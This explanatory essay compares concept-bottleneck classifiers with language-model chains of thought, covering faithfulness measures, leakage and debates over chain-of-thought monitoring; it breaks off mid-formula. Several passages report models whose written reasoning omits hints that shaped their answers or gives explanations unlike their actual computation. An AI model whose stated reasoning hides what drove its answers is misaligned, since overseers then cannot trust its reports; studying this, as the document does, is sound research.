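# Treating chain-of-thought text as a natural-language concept bottleneck

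## How a concept-bottleneck classifier and a reasoning language model reach an answer

A concept-bottleneck model is a classifier that works in two stages. It first predicts a list of human-named properties, such as the colour of a bird's wings, and then predicts a label from that list alone. A language model that reasons in writing also produces readable text between input and output, namely the chain of thought it writes after the question and before the final answer. This similarity suggests that reading the chain of thought shows what the answer is based on, as reading the list does for the label. That inference depends on whether the chain of thought limits what the language model can answer in the way that the list limits what the classifier can label.

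*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced chain-of-thought prompting, called the text an "interpretable window" into the model's behaviour, but said that fully explaining the computations behind an answer remained an open question. *Simulating Concept Bottlenecks with Vision-Language Models* turns the comparison with concept bottlenecks into a working system. A vision-language model, which takes images and produces text, describes visual concepts, and a small pipeline extracts the concepts from the descriptions and classifies the image.

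### The concept-bottleneck model

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the current form of the architecture, reviving an idea that others had applied to faces and animals a decade earlier. One network, g, maps the input x to a vector c of k concept values. A second network, the label predictor f, maps c to the label y. The prediction is f(g(x)), so f never receives the input itself. Koh and colleagues resized one layer of an ordinary neural network to k units and added a training penalty that pulls each unit towards one named concept. Training therefore requires concept annotations as well as labels, but the trained model needs only the input.

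Koh and colleagues tested this on knee x-rays, where the model predicts ten clinical findings, such as bone spurs, and uses them to grade arthritis. They also tested it on 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, each labeled with 312 yes/no attributes. Each annotation came from a single crowdworker who was not a birding expert, and workers disagreed over such matters as whether a belly was red or rufous. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. For example, if more than half the crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labeled as having black wings. They then kept only the attributes present in at least ten species, which left 112. A property with several possible values becomes several concepts. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) explains that "wing color" becomes one yes/no concept for red wings, another for brown wings,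 and so on.

For example, the network g might turn a photograph of a crow into 112 scores, including 3 for black wings and −4 for red wings (the scores and weights here are invented). A logistic function would convert these two scores into probabilities of about 0.95 and 0.02. For birds, f is a single linear layer with one weight for each pairing of a concept with a species, or 22,400 weights in all. For each species, it multiplies every score by the corresponding weight and adds up the products. If the crow's weights on the two wing concepts are 2 and −1, they contribute 2 × 3 + (−1) × (−4) = 10 to the crow's total. A red bird with weights of −1 and 2 gets −11 from the same two scores. The species with the highest total becomes the label.

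The calculation that produces the label also provides an explanation for it. *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bird that the model labels a parrot because of a pointed beak and red plumage. A user can also change a concept value by hand and see whether the label changes. Both uses depend on f predicting the species only from the 112 concept values that g produces. If g gives two photographs the same values, f must give them the same species, however much the photographs differ.

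The bottleneck can carry graded values as well as plain yes/no statements. Lockhart and colleagues distinguish hard concept values, which a threshold has turned into 0 or 1, from soft ones, which stay as probabilities. The raw scores in the crow example are also soft.

### Three ways to train it

Koh and colleagues compared three training modes. They differ in what f learns from and in whether label errors can reshape the concepts.

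In the independent mode, the two networks train separately. The network g learns to predict the annotated concepts from images, and f learns to predict labels from the annotated concepts themselves. When the finished model runs, f receives g's predictions, which are noisier than the annotations it trained on. The sequential mode removes that mismatch: g trains first, and f then learns from g's outputs. In the joint mode both networks train at once, and the quantity they minimise, summed over the training examples, is

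L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ · Σ_j L_j(g_j(x), c_j)

Here L_Y is the error on the label, L_j is the error on the j-th concept, and λ weights concept errors relative to label errors. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes a standard network whose middle layer need not match the named concepts. As λ grows without limit, the result approaches the sequential mode. Koh and colleagues chose λ = 1 for the knee data and λ = 0.01 for the bird data.

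| Training | What f learns from | Error on species | Average error on bird concepts | Error on knee grade (0–3 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Annotated concepts | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | Outputs of a finished g | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 |
| Joint | Outputs of g as g changes | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 |
| Standard network | No concept training | 17.5% | – | 0.441 |

The knee column gives root-mean-square error, and all figures come from images that Koh and colleagues held back from training. The bottleneck does not increase error on the knee images. It does lower accuracy on the bird images, but the joint mode recovers most of the loss because it lets errors in the predicted label adjust the concept values. In *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of more than 100 works on these models, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) list joint training among the most common strategies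 but warn that it can cause leakage, in which concept values carry information about the label beyond what their names mean.

The choice of training mode can greatly change individual predictions. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports that four models each misclassified the same herring gull differently. The independent model labelled it a California gull, the sequential model a red-legged kittiwake and one joint model a Western gull. A second joint model, which passed its concept scores through a logistic function, labelled it a Nashville warbler, a small songbird. One bird is weak evidence about error rates, but all four models had a concept layer between image and label, so having that layer does not by itself determine a model's prediction.

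### How a transformer writes its reasoning

From here on, Q stands for the question, T for the reasoning text and A for the answer.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current large language models are transformers, networks made of many layers that run in order. One run through the layers, called a forward pass, produces a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one token, appends it to the context and runs another pass. The model generates both its reasoning and its answer this way, one token at a time.

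*Why think step by step?* (2023) gives the example question "What is the climate of France's capital?" A model might answer directly, but it is more likely to succeed if it first states what the capital is. If it writes "The capital of France is Paris," that sentence is T. The model uses one forward pass to generate each token of T, and when it begins A, its context contains both the question and T.

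Within a pass, each layer computes a vector, called a hidden state, at every token position. Positions exchange information through attention. The layer derives a query vector, a key vector and a value vector from each position's vector. To update a position, it takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of each position it may draw on, and divides by the square root of the number of entries in the key. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the layer averages the values using those weights. For example, scores of 2, 0 and 0 give the first position 79% of the weight and split the rest equally between the other two. *Machine Learning* (2025), a textbook, suggests thinking of each key as a detector for certain kinds of query, which directs attention to the value at the same position.

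Information moves through the text only from earlier positions to later ones. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, sets the attention score of every later position to minus infinity, so that its weight becomes zero. Positions in the chain of thought T can therefore draw on the question Q and earlier parts of T, while positions in the answer A can draw on Q, all of T and earlier parts of A. Within a pass, information also moves only from earlier layers to later ones. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), the result of a late layer can get back to an early one only through the written token.

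No position depends on what comes after it, so its keys and values stay the same for the rest of the generation (*PolarQuant*, 2025). Software can therefore store the keys and values of all past tokens, at every layer, in a key-value cache. For each new token, the model computes one new key and one new value per attention unit and adds them to the cache. *Beyond Speedup* (2026) states that this reduces the work at each step from growing with the square of the text's length to growing in proportion to the length.

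The cache exists for speed, but it also makes clear what the answer draws on. When the model produces the first token of A, attention retrieves stored vectors for every token of the question and the reasoning. The vectors at the word "Paris" depend on the question as well as the word, so they would differ if the same sentence had followed another question. H denotes the hidden states at the positions of T, to distinguish them from the words.

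### The two factorisations

Both processes can be described compactly using probabilities, where p(A | Q, T) is the probability of the answer given the question and the text.

Language model: p(T, A | Q) = p(T | Q) · p(A | Q, T)

Concept-bottleneck model: p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) · p(y | c)

At this level, the two designs differ only in that the last term of the first line contains Q, while the last term of the second line does not contain x.

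The first line is the chain rule of probability, so it holds for any system that produces a text and then an answer. Applied to a classifier, the same rule would end in p(y | x, c), and removing the x requires a deliberate choice of architecture. Knab and colleagues describe the result as an assumption that, once the concepts are known, the input adds no information about the label. The architecture guarantees this for the label that the model outputs. For the bird's real species, whether the assumption holds depends on the list of concepts. If the list omits something that matters, the model either loses accuracy or encodes the missing information in the values of the concepts it has.

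Koh and colleagues considered a classifier that, like a reasoning language model, predicts c from x and then predicts y from both x and c. They did not count it as a bottleneck, and described it as using concepts as auxiliary features, with a side channel from x to y. They objected that the side channel may carry its own version of a concept, so a user who changes the concept's value cannot isolate its effect on the label. By this standard, an ordinary chain of thought is also a set of auxiliary features.

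Researchers who study language models use the same diagram. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, draw one route from the question Q through the reasoning text T to the answer A, and a second, the direct path, for any influence of Q on A that does not pass through T. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, write out both factorisations for language models. The ideal one ends in p(A | T), and practical models use p(A | Q, T) instead. They explain that practical models keep Q because many different texts can validly support one answer, and a model that had to answer from its text alone from the start of training might learn to write degenerate texts that merely reveal the answer. The question also helps the model interpret what it has written. The Paris example shows that this need is ordinary. "The capital of France is Paris" is true and useful, but a model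 without access to Q could not tell from it whether the question concerned the city's climate or its population.

Mutual information measures how much information passes through each stage. I(X;Y) is the number of bits of uncertainty about X that knowing Y removes. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, so an accurate report of the toss has one bit of mutual information with it, and the toss of a second, unrelated coin has none.

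By the data processing inequality, the output of a stage that receives only an earlier stage's output cannot carry more information about the original input than that earlier output does. For the classifier, this means that I(x;ŷ) ≤ I(x;c), where ŷ is the predicted label and c holds the values that f actually receives. *Think Deep, Speak Once* (2026) applies the inequality to a language system whose second stage works only from the first stage's output, and concludes that further computation in the second stage cannot recover what the first has discarded.

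The bound barely limits how much information the bird model can pass to its final prediction, because picking one of 200 species takes at most 7.6 bits and 112 hard yes/no values can hold up to 112 bits. In practice, the requirement that each value track a named attribute constrains the classifier more.

For the language model, the inequality sets no such limit on the answer, because the last stage receives the input again. If a concept layer held the same values for every photograph, the classifier would have to give every photograph the same label. If a language model wrote only "Let me think about this" before every answer, the mutual information between Q and T would be zero, but the model could still answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France and "Rome" when asked for the capital of Italy.

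## What it would mean for written reasoning to constrain the answer

Three premises would have to be true for a chain of thought to show a reader what the answer rests on:

1. Whatever the answer takes from the question passes through the text.
2. The model computes the answer from the text.
3. The words mean to the model what they mean to a reader.

Suppose a model assessing a loan application writes "The applicant's income is too low" and answers "Refuse." A reader will conclude that income decided the answer. If the answer also draws on the applicant's postcode, which appears in the question but not in the model's text, the reader has missed part of the reason for the refusal. If the model would have refused whatever it had written, the sentence about income did not produce the refusal. And if training has led the model to write "income is too low" for anyone from certain postcodes, the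 refusal does follow from the sentence, but the reader misunderstands what it indicates.

A concept-bottleneck model is designed to make all three premises true. Its label predictor f receives only the concept values, so the architecture guarantees that f computes the label from them and that nothing bypasses them. Whether each value represents its named concept depends on the training penalty, which reduces errors but does not eliminate them. Each trained model therefore needs its own evidence that, for example, the unit for black wings tracks black wings.

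None of the premises is guaranteed to hold for an ordinary language model. The model can answer directly from the question without using the text. The usual objective also does not check the text against the computation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that this objective evaluates a chain of thought by the answer and does not require an accurate self-description. Language models learn to write from human text, which is some reason to expect their words to have ordinary meanings, but does not ensure that they do.

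### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

Jia and colleagues define three properties that make the first two premises measurable:

- **Sufficiency:** the text determines the answer, so H(A|T) is low.
- **Completeness:** given the text, the question adds almost nothing about the answer, so I(Q;A|T) is near zero.
- **Necessity:** the answer depends causally on the text, so changing the text can change the answer.

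H followed by brackets stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and is unrelated to the hidden states H. H(A|T) is the average number of bits of uncertainty about the answer that remain once someone knows the text. I(Q;A|T) is the average number of those bits that knowing the question would then remove, which equals H(A|T) − H(A|Q,T).

Completeness corresponds to the premise that nothing bypasses the text, and necessity to the premise that the model computes the answer from it. Sufficiency adds that the text contains enough to determine the answer. Text could meet all three conditions even if its words did not have their ordinary meaning.

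An example shows how the properties differ. Suppose the question Q consists of two independent fair coin tosses, u and v, each recorded as 0 or 1, and the model always writes u as its text T.

If the model then copies u from the text as its answer, all three properties hold. The text leaves no uncertainty about the answer, the question adds no further information, and changing the written 0 to a 1 changes the answer. If the model answers with v instead, the text does not help predict the answer, and one full bit of information passes from the question to the answer without going through the text.

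If the model answers with u but reads it directly from the question, both information measures still look perfect because the text always matches the answer. However, editing the text does not change the answer.

Three more ways of answering complete the picture:

| How the model produces A | Uncertainty about A given T (bits) | Bits that Q then removes | Does editing T affect A? |
|---|---|---|---|
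| Copies u from the text | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Reads u from the question | 0 | 0 | No |
| Reads v from the question | 1 | 1 | No |
| Compares u in the text with v in the question: 0 if equal, 1 if not | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Copies u from the text but flips it at random a quarter of the time | 0.81 | 0 | Yes |
| Ignores everything and tosses a new coin | 1 | 0 | No |

Jia and colleagues call the properties logically independent. This is right for necessity, because every pattern of the two information measures in the table occurs both with and without it. Sufficiency and completeness, however, are linked. The question cannot remove more uncertainty than the text leaves, so I(Q;A|T) can never exceed H(A|T), and a text that fully settles the answer must be complete. A complete text can still leave the answer uncertain. When the model tosses a new coin, for example, the text is complete only because the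 question is as uninformative about the answer as the text is.

The models in the first two rows of the table also produce identical transcripts. If the tosses are 1 and 0, both write "1" and answer "1", and their transcripts match for every other pair of tosses. No number of transcripts could show which model produced them. Establishing necessity requires changing the text and observing the answer.

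Transcripts can also mislead about completeness, because both information measures are averages. Suppose the model copies u from the text except in 1% of questions, where a hint in the question makes it give the opposite answer. The question then adds only 0.08 bits on average, even though the text points to the opposite of the model's answer in all of those cases.

Other researchers use "sufficiency" and "necessity" for different properties. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines both relative to the correct answer. Sufficiency is the probability that inserting a text would turn a wrong answer into a right one while the question remains in the model's context. A step's necessity is the probability that the model would no longer reach the right answer if someone corrupted that step and the model continued from there.

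By this standard, "The capital of France is Paris" could be sufficient for a question about the climate of France's capital, but not by the standard of Jia and colleagues, because the sentence alone does not determine the answer.

Yu and colleagues' definitions suit their goal of shortening texts. On grade-school mathematics problems, one version of their pruning method cut the average text from 114 words to 27 and raised accuracy from 90% to 97%. This pruning identifies steps that help a model answer correctly, but it does not show which steps produced a particular answer, whether right or wrong.

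### A text that says only "the answer is B"

Written reasoning can constrain a model's answer without showing why the model chose it. Suppose a model selects option B on a multiple-choice question within a single forward pass, writes "The answer is B" and then copies the letter. The text is sufficient because it determines the answer, and complete because the question adds nothing further. It is also necessary, because the model answers C if someone changes the B to a C. The words have their ordinary meaning too.

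All three premises are true here, and the conclusion is true in a narrow sense, because the answer does rest on that sentence. But the premises concern how the text leads to the answer, and they don't limit how much of the work the model does before it writes anything. A bird classifier could have the same defect if its list of concepts included "is a crow." The list prevents this only because people chose attributes for it that many species share, such as wing colour. A language model can use any words in its reasoning because it has no such list.

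Researchers who score written explanations met this problem before reasoning models became common. *RORA* (2024) notes that a bad explanation can score very highly on an information measure by restating the label. One remedy compares an explanation with an empty one that merely combines the question and its answer into a statement. *RORA* objects that the empty explanation also contains the label, so it leaves almost no uncertainty for a good explanation to remove. It proposes separating out the part of an explanation that gives away the label and scoring only the rest.

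An older measure, leakage-adjusted simulatability, keeps the whole explanation but separates examples where the explanation gives away the answer ("leakage") from those where it does not. As *REV* (2022) describes it, a second model tries to predict the first model's answer with and without the explanation. The score is the gain in accuracy from the explanation, averaged within each group and then across the two groups.

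Suppose 90 of 100 explanations give away the answer and raise accuracy by 50 percentage points, while the other ten raise it by 10. The plain average is 46 points, but the adjusted score is 30. The adjustment reduces the reward for restating the answer, but explanations that do so still contribute 25 of the 30 points.

A long chain of thought may behave like the one-sentence text if it ends by stating its result. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) proposes that, when a model reads a completed chain, an explicit statement such as "the answer is X" determines the final answer more than the intermediate steps do. The model may still have used those steps to reach X while writing. If the hypothesis is right, an experimenter could find that the text is necessary by editing only the last line, or that it is unnecessary by editing only the steps. Researchers who report a result about necessity therefore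 have to specify which words they changed.

### How Jia and colleagues measure the properties

Jia and colleagues measure sufficiency by giving the text to a separate reference model and computing the entropy of its predictions for the answer. Low entropy means the text is informative to an outside observer. Using the original model would be circular, because the question is whether the text itself contains the information.

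Two further measures use attention masks, which prevent some positions from drawing on others. Jia and colleagues compare the model's normal distribution over answers with its distribution under a mask, using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they separate. If the model normally gives B a probability of 90% and C 10%, but gives each 50% under the mask, the divergence is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits.

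The completeness test stops the answer from attending to the question. A large divergence between the masked and unmasked answer distributions then suggests a direct path from question to answer. The necessity test stops the answer from attending to the reasoning text, and a large divergence suggests that the model was using the text. The completeness mask can still let information about the question through, because the answer attends to hidden states at the text's positions, and those states were computed with attention to the question. The masked distribution therefore does not show what the model would answer from the words alone.

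The remaining measures use gradients. For each token, Jia and colleagues compute how much a tiny change in the token's input vector would change the model's error on the answer. They add up these sensitivities separately for the question, the reasoning text and the answer. If the totals are 2, 6 and 2, the question's share is 20% and the reasoning text's share is 60%. A small share for the question indicates completeness, and a large share for the reasoning text indicates necessity.

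These shares approximate the effect of very small changes, but replacing a sentence is a large change. They also depend on length, because each additional token adds to the text's total.

To check the measures, Jia and colleagues added hints to questions from GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. They kept only the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Four language models then judged whether each text openly acknowledged the hint's influence. They found an acknowledgment in 89.4% of these cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, so Jia and colleagues treated Qwen3-8B as the more faithful model.

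The entropy and gradient measures ranked the two models in that order. The masked measure of necessity ranked them in the wrong order, because hiding the text changed Qwen3-8B's answers less than the other model's. All the differences were statistically significant, so chance variation between examples is unlikely to explain the reversal. Jia and colleagues infer that this measure is biased and should not be relied on alone.

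The two-bit example suggests one possible source of the bias. A model that normally copies u from the text might read u from the question when a mask hides the text. Its answer would stay the same and the divergence would be zero, even though changing the written digit while the text was visible would have changed the answer. Masking tests whether the model can give the same answer without the text, while necessity concerns whether the model uses the text when it is available.

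The masked measure of completeness has a different weakness. It becomes erratic when the model assigns its answer a probability close to 1, as models often do after training. Jia and colleagues therefore rely mainly on the gradient measures, which they also use to assess training methods meant to make answers depend on the text.

The check is modest evidence, because with only two models, a measure unrelated to faithfulness would have an even chance of ranking them correctly. The standard of comparison is also questionable, because a model's failure to mention a hint does not show how the hint reached the answer. Jia and colleagues describe their measures as diagnostics, not definitive causal tests.

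### Whether to rely on the text

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that chains of thought are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. "Necessary" and "sufficient" here concern what a person needs to understand a model, not the relation between the text and the answer.

In their account, an explanation is faithful if it gives a correct simplified picture of the causes that matter, so the text need not record every internal operation. The individual steps must make a difference to the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on the stated reasoning, and the text must disclose all the critical causes. They add a fourth requirement, that the reasoning be sound, and call the four jointly necessary. The fourth is hard to reconcile with the others, because they also accept that a model can reason badly, and an accurate account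 of bad reasoning would be unsound.

In one of their examples, a model calculates the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. It writes that the third side is 16 cm, which is wrong, but later uses the correct length of 13 cm without comment and reaches the right perimeter of 30 cm. Following the written steps would have given 33 cm, so part of the computation must have taken place outside them.

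In another example, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining something like a lookup table for approximate sums with more exact calculation. When researchers asked how it had found the answer, its explanation was the carrying method taught in school. This is weaker evidence about chains of thought, because the explanation came after the answer.

Barez and colleagues attribute such failures to a mismatch between the model's computation and its prose. A transformer processes information along many routes at once, while a text gives one step at a time and can usually describe only one route. The routes can also substitute for each other. If someone deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a text about the square root of 144, the model may still answer 12 because it has memorised the fact. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that much of the evidence for this account comes from small models.

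Barez and colleagues also estimated how often researchers rely on chain-of-thought text as an accurate account of the computation. They used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers, dated between April 2024 and June 2025, that mention chain of thought in their abstracts. In 21.7% of the papers, a method or safety argument depended on the text being accurate in this sense. The share was 40% among medical papers, though there were only 35 of them. Barez and colleagues recommend continuing to use chains of thought for communication and monitoring, but testing their faithfulness before treating them as explanations.

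The opposing view is that the text is a readable part of the computation and is worth reading even if it leaves things out. Barez and colleagues included a version of this view among the alternatives in their 2025 edition. In that version, a model may need the intermediate steps to reach its answer on hard problems, so the text contributes to the answer rather than only justifying it afterwards.

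One argument for this view is that testing whether the answer depends on the text alone does not show whether the text is accurate. In the two-bit example, a model that writes u but computes its answer directly from the question has still stated exactly what its answer depends on. The three premises are one way to make the text a reliable guide, but a single internal process can also produce both an accurate text and the answer.

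People also rarely meet the standard of completeness when they explain their own decisions. Dependence on the text is not always desirable, either. If a model ignores a false statement inserted into its reasoning, it fails a test of necessity but gives the better answer. Substitution between routes also complicates the study of a network's internal components. When researchers disable one component, another often takes over its function, but they have not concluded that studying components is pointless.

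Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, offer experimental support for treating the text as part of the computation. They argue that a text which omits an influential hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, because any short account of a computation spread across a network must leave something out. They tested whether such texts still affect the answer by separating two effects of a hint that a Stanford professor favours a particular option:

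- The direct effect is the change in that option's probability when the question gains the hint but the text stays as the model wrote it without the hint.
- The indirect effect is the change when the question stays free of the hint but the text is one that the model wrote after seeing it.

The indirect effect differed reliably from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, so part of the hint's influence passed through the text. A reader would still find that part hard to identify, because the texts never mentioned the hint. The direct effect was often of similar size, which means that part of the influence also bypassed the text.

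Zaman and Srivastava also found that, across 16 texts per question, one model mentioned the professor at least once in nearly 90% of cases, which suggests that some omissions reflect brevity. But a person who sees only one of the 16 texts may still miss the hint, and the rate hardly rose for the three models when the hint was less conspicuous. The language model used to detect mentions was also unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their other tests on texts that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

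Barez and colleagues accept that checking whether a model mentions a hint can overstate unfaithfulness, but say that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is still dangerous. Much of the disagreement is about how much a text must reveal for a given use. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (METR, 2025) reports experiments suggesting that chains of thought might contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice. METR, which evaluates AI systems, does not require the text to contain everything relevant to every decision. A partial account can be enough for a monitor looking for signs of one kind of misconduct, but not for a doctor who needs to know every factor behind a diagnosis.

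## Why a concept layer can itself carry more than its labels

A concept layer can pass on much more than its named concepts. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* reduced the knee x-ray model's layer from ten clinical findings to one. A single finding is weak evidence of the arthritis grade, and a label predictor given its true value had an error of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the finding. The jointly trained models had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, although everything they used from the x-ray had to pass through one number. With all ten findings, the joint model's error was 0.42.

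The jointly trained concept value must have carried more than the finding it was named for. Joint training adjusts the concept unit to reduce errors in the predicted grade, so the unit can learn to estimate the grade as well as the finding. The independently trained models, whose concept units are not adjusted this way, had errors of 0.58 to 0.79, close to those of the predictor that received true values.

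The researchers also made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a concept value. For "wing pattern" the maps covered the whole bird, and for "leg color" they missed the leg, even with independent training. The maps are weaker evidence, because the researchers suspect that saliency methods suit these models poorly. The bird annotations also give every member of a species the same attributes, so a network can infer leg color by recognizing the species.

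### Irrelevant concepts that predict the label

Leakage can occur even when the concept network and label predictor are trained separately. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a model to classify handwritten digits as odd or even using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The images contained no fours or fives, so both concepts were false for every image, and a predictor given their true values could only guess, with 50% accuracy. They trained the concept network first, froze it, and then trained a label predictor on the two probabilities it produced. The label predictor reached 69% accuracy.

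*GlanceNets* (2022) describes a version of the test in which the concept network first learns from labelled fours and fives. A second classifier then learns to tell odd from even on the other eight digits, and any accuracy above 50% counts as leakage.

A soft score carries extra information because the network learns a boundary between fours and everything else, and the score depends on an image's distance from that boundary. A 9 that resembles a 4 may score higher than a 0, though neither is a 4. An image's two concept scores together place it on a rough map of digit shapes, and the label predictor can learn which areas of the map contain odd digits. Mahinpei and colleagues found that the "is a 4" score largely preserved the images' order along the direction in which they vary most. Position along that direction alone predicts whether a digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy.

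A label predictor can do well even with concepts that have no meaningful connection to the label. In another test, each concept recorded whether a random weighted sum of an image's pixels fell below a random cutoff. The task was again to separate odd from even digits, this time using only 0, 1, 6 and 7. With 100 such concepts, soft values gave 92% accuracy, not far below the 99% that a similar network achieved from the pixels themselves.

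Mahinpei and colleagues also tested what happens when a relevant concept is missing. They generated data with three independent yes/no concepts and a label that was positive when at least two were true. The label depends on the third concept only when the first two disagree, so a predictor that knows only the first two can average no more than 75% accuracy. A jointly trained model with two soft values, one for each of those concepts, exceeded 90%. Both values carried information about the third concept, which had no unit of its own. Adding an unlabelled unit did not solve the problem. The new unit did not reliably capture the missing concept, and the labelled units still mixed several concepts.

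### Measuring leakage in bits

Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as the information about the label that soft values add to hard ones. With c for the hard values and ĉ for the soft values, this is

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Suppose a photograph shows one of two equally likely species, both with dark wings. The hard value of "dark wing" is 1 for both, so it leaves one bit of uncertainty about the species. If the soft value is always 0.9 for the first species and 0.6 for the second, it leaves no uncertainty, so the leakage is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. A reader would take 0.6 to mean that the model is less sure about the wings, but the label predictor can use it to identify the second species.

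Real scores would overlap. If three-quarters of the photographs of the first species and one-quarter of those of the second scored 0.9, and the rest scored 0.6, the soft value would leave 0.81 bits of uncertainty. The leakage would be 0.19 bits.

Ragkousis and Parbhoo found a similar pair in the bird data. When they kept only 45 of the 112 concepts, their model could not distinguish red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers by the hard, yes-or-no values. It separated them by the probability of a solid breast pattern, which was below 70% for the red-bellied species. They had calibrated the probabilities, adjusting them so that concepts rated at 70% are present about 70% of the time. They argue that people can often make sense of a rule based on such probabilities. Leaked information can therefore be intelligible, provided the reader knows that the label depends on a concept's probability and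 not only on its hard value.

The formula misses some mismatches between a value and its name. If the label predictor receives only hard values, ĉ equals c and the formula gives zero, whatever those values represent. Hard versions of the 100 random pixel concepts still predicted odd or even with 78% accuracy.

A low score also does not show that the label depends on the concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a related measure, which subtracts the information a concept's true value gives about the label from the information its predicted value gives. In a single training run, an ordinary concept-bottleneck model scored 0.052, while a variant that predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts scored 0.002.

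### Hard values and what they cost

The usual training penalty makes leakage possible because it rewards a unit for containing its concept but does not discourage the unit from containing anything else (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025, *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*). In the worst case, one unit could encode the whole image and still satisfy the penalty.

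Hard values of 0 or 1 remove this extra detail. A threshold of 0.5 turns both 0.9 and 0.6 into 1, so the label predictor can no longer use this concept to tell the two dark-winged species apart. If no other concept distinguishes them, the model loses accuracy.

The loss of accuracy can be large when the list of concepts is incomplete. With the 45 bird concepts, Ragkousis and Parbhoo compared hard and soft values from the same concept network, using the same type of label predictor. Hard values gave 56% accuracy and soft values 65%. Joint training raised accuracy to 72%, and a network without a concept layer reached 84%. On handwritten digits described only by coarse measurements such as thickness and slant, hard values gave 46% and joint training up to 98%. The joint model predicted the measurements less accurately, at 83% instead of 90%. Leakage fell as they added bird concepts to the list.

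Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, identify a second reason for the loss. Most models predict each concept separately, so they cannot represent the fact that "fur" and "scales" exclude each other. A label predictor that receives soft values can learn to allow for this, but one that receives hard values may have to classify an animal with both. Their remedy is to predict the concepts in sequence, with each prediction taking the earlier ones into account. They tested it on the full list of 112 bird concepts, which is complete in the sense that it contains all the information about the species that the image does:

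| Model | Species correct | All 112 concepts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent training | 72.8% | 48.1% |
| Soft, joint training, λ = 1 | 75.4% | 47.7% |
| Soft, joint training, λ = 0.01 | 82.1% | 0.1% |
| Hard | 79.5% | 68.0% |
| Hard, concepts in sequence | 81.7% | 81.4% |

With λ at 0.01 instead of 1, the joint model predicts the species correctly more often but almost never gets every concept right. The last column is a strict test, however. The joint model of Koh and colleagues, which used the same λ, had an average error of 3.1% per concept. If the errors were independent, all 112 concepts would be right in about 3% of photographs.

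Leakage cannot fully explain why the soft models predict concepts less accurately than the hard model, although Havasi and colleagues blame it. In independent training, errors in predicting the label never affect the concepts, yet the independently trained model also got all 112 concepts right in only 48% of cases. The hard model trained for 150 passes through the data and the soft ones for 60, which may account for some of the difference.

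Almudévar and colleagues propose keeping graded values but limiting what they contain. They add a second penalty that pulls each unit towards a target determined only by its concept, such as +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The probabilities 0.9 and 0.6 correspond to raw scores (before the logistic function) of about 2.2 and 0.4. The penalty would pull both scores towards 3, so the difference between the two dark-winged species would shrink.

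### Designs that add a route around the concepts

Some designs include a separate channel for information that the named concepts don't capture. Havasi and colleagues add unnamed yes/no units, 100 for the bird data, and the label predictor receives these along with the named concepts. Koh and colleagues objected to this kind of side channel.

The side channel of Havasi and colleagues is optional when the model makes a prediction. A small extra network estimates the unnamed values from the named ones. Using these estimates in place of the values computed from the image gives a prediction based on the named concepts alone. A user can then compare the predictions with and without the side channel. The comparison also provides an estimate of how complete the list is:

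C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

For example, if an image is enough to tell which of four equally likely species it shows, it provides two bits about the species. If the concept "dark wing" is true of two of the four, it provides one bit, so C is 0.5. A score of 1 means the image provides no information about the species beyond what the concepts provide.

Havasi and colleagues trained models on parts of the concept list. With the side channel, accuracy matched that of a leaky joint model, and without it, that of a hard model with no side channel. They conclude that the side channel holds exactly the information that leaks in the joint model. Equal accuracy doesn't fully support this conclusion, because two models can be right equally often for different reasons. The design shows how much the label depends on unnamed information, but the unnamed units may have no meaning a person can recognise.

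Concept embedding models, which Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, introduced, widen the concept layer itself. For each concept i, the network computes one vector for "present", ĉᵢ⁺, and one for "absent", ĉᵢ⁻. It also computes a probability pᵢ that the concept is present, and passes on the mixture

ĉᵢ = pᵢ · ĉᵢ⁺ + (1 − pᵢ) · ĉᵢ⁻

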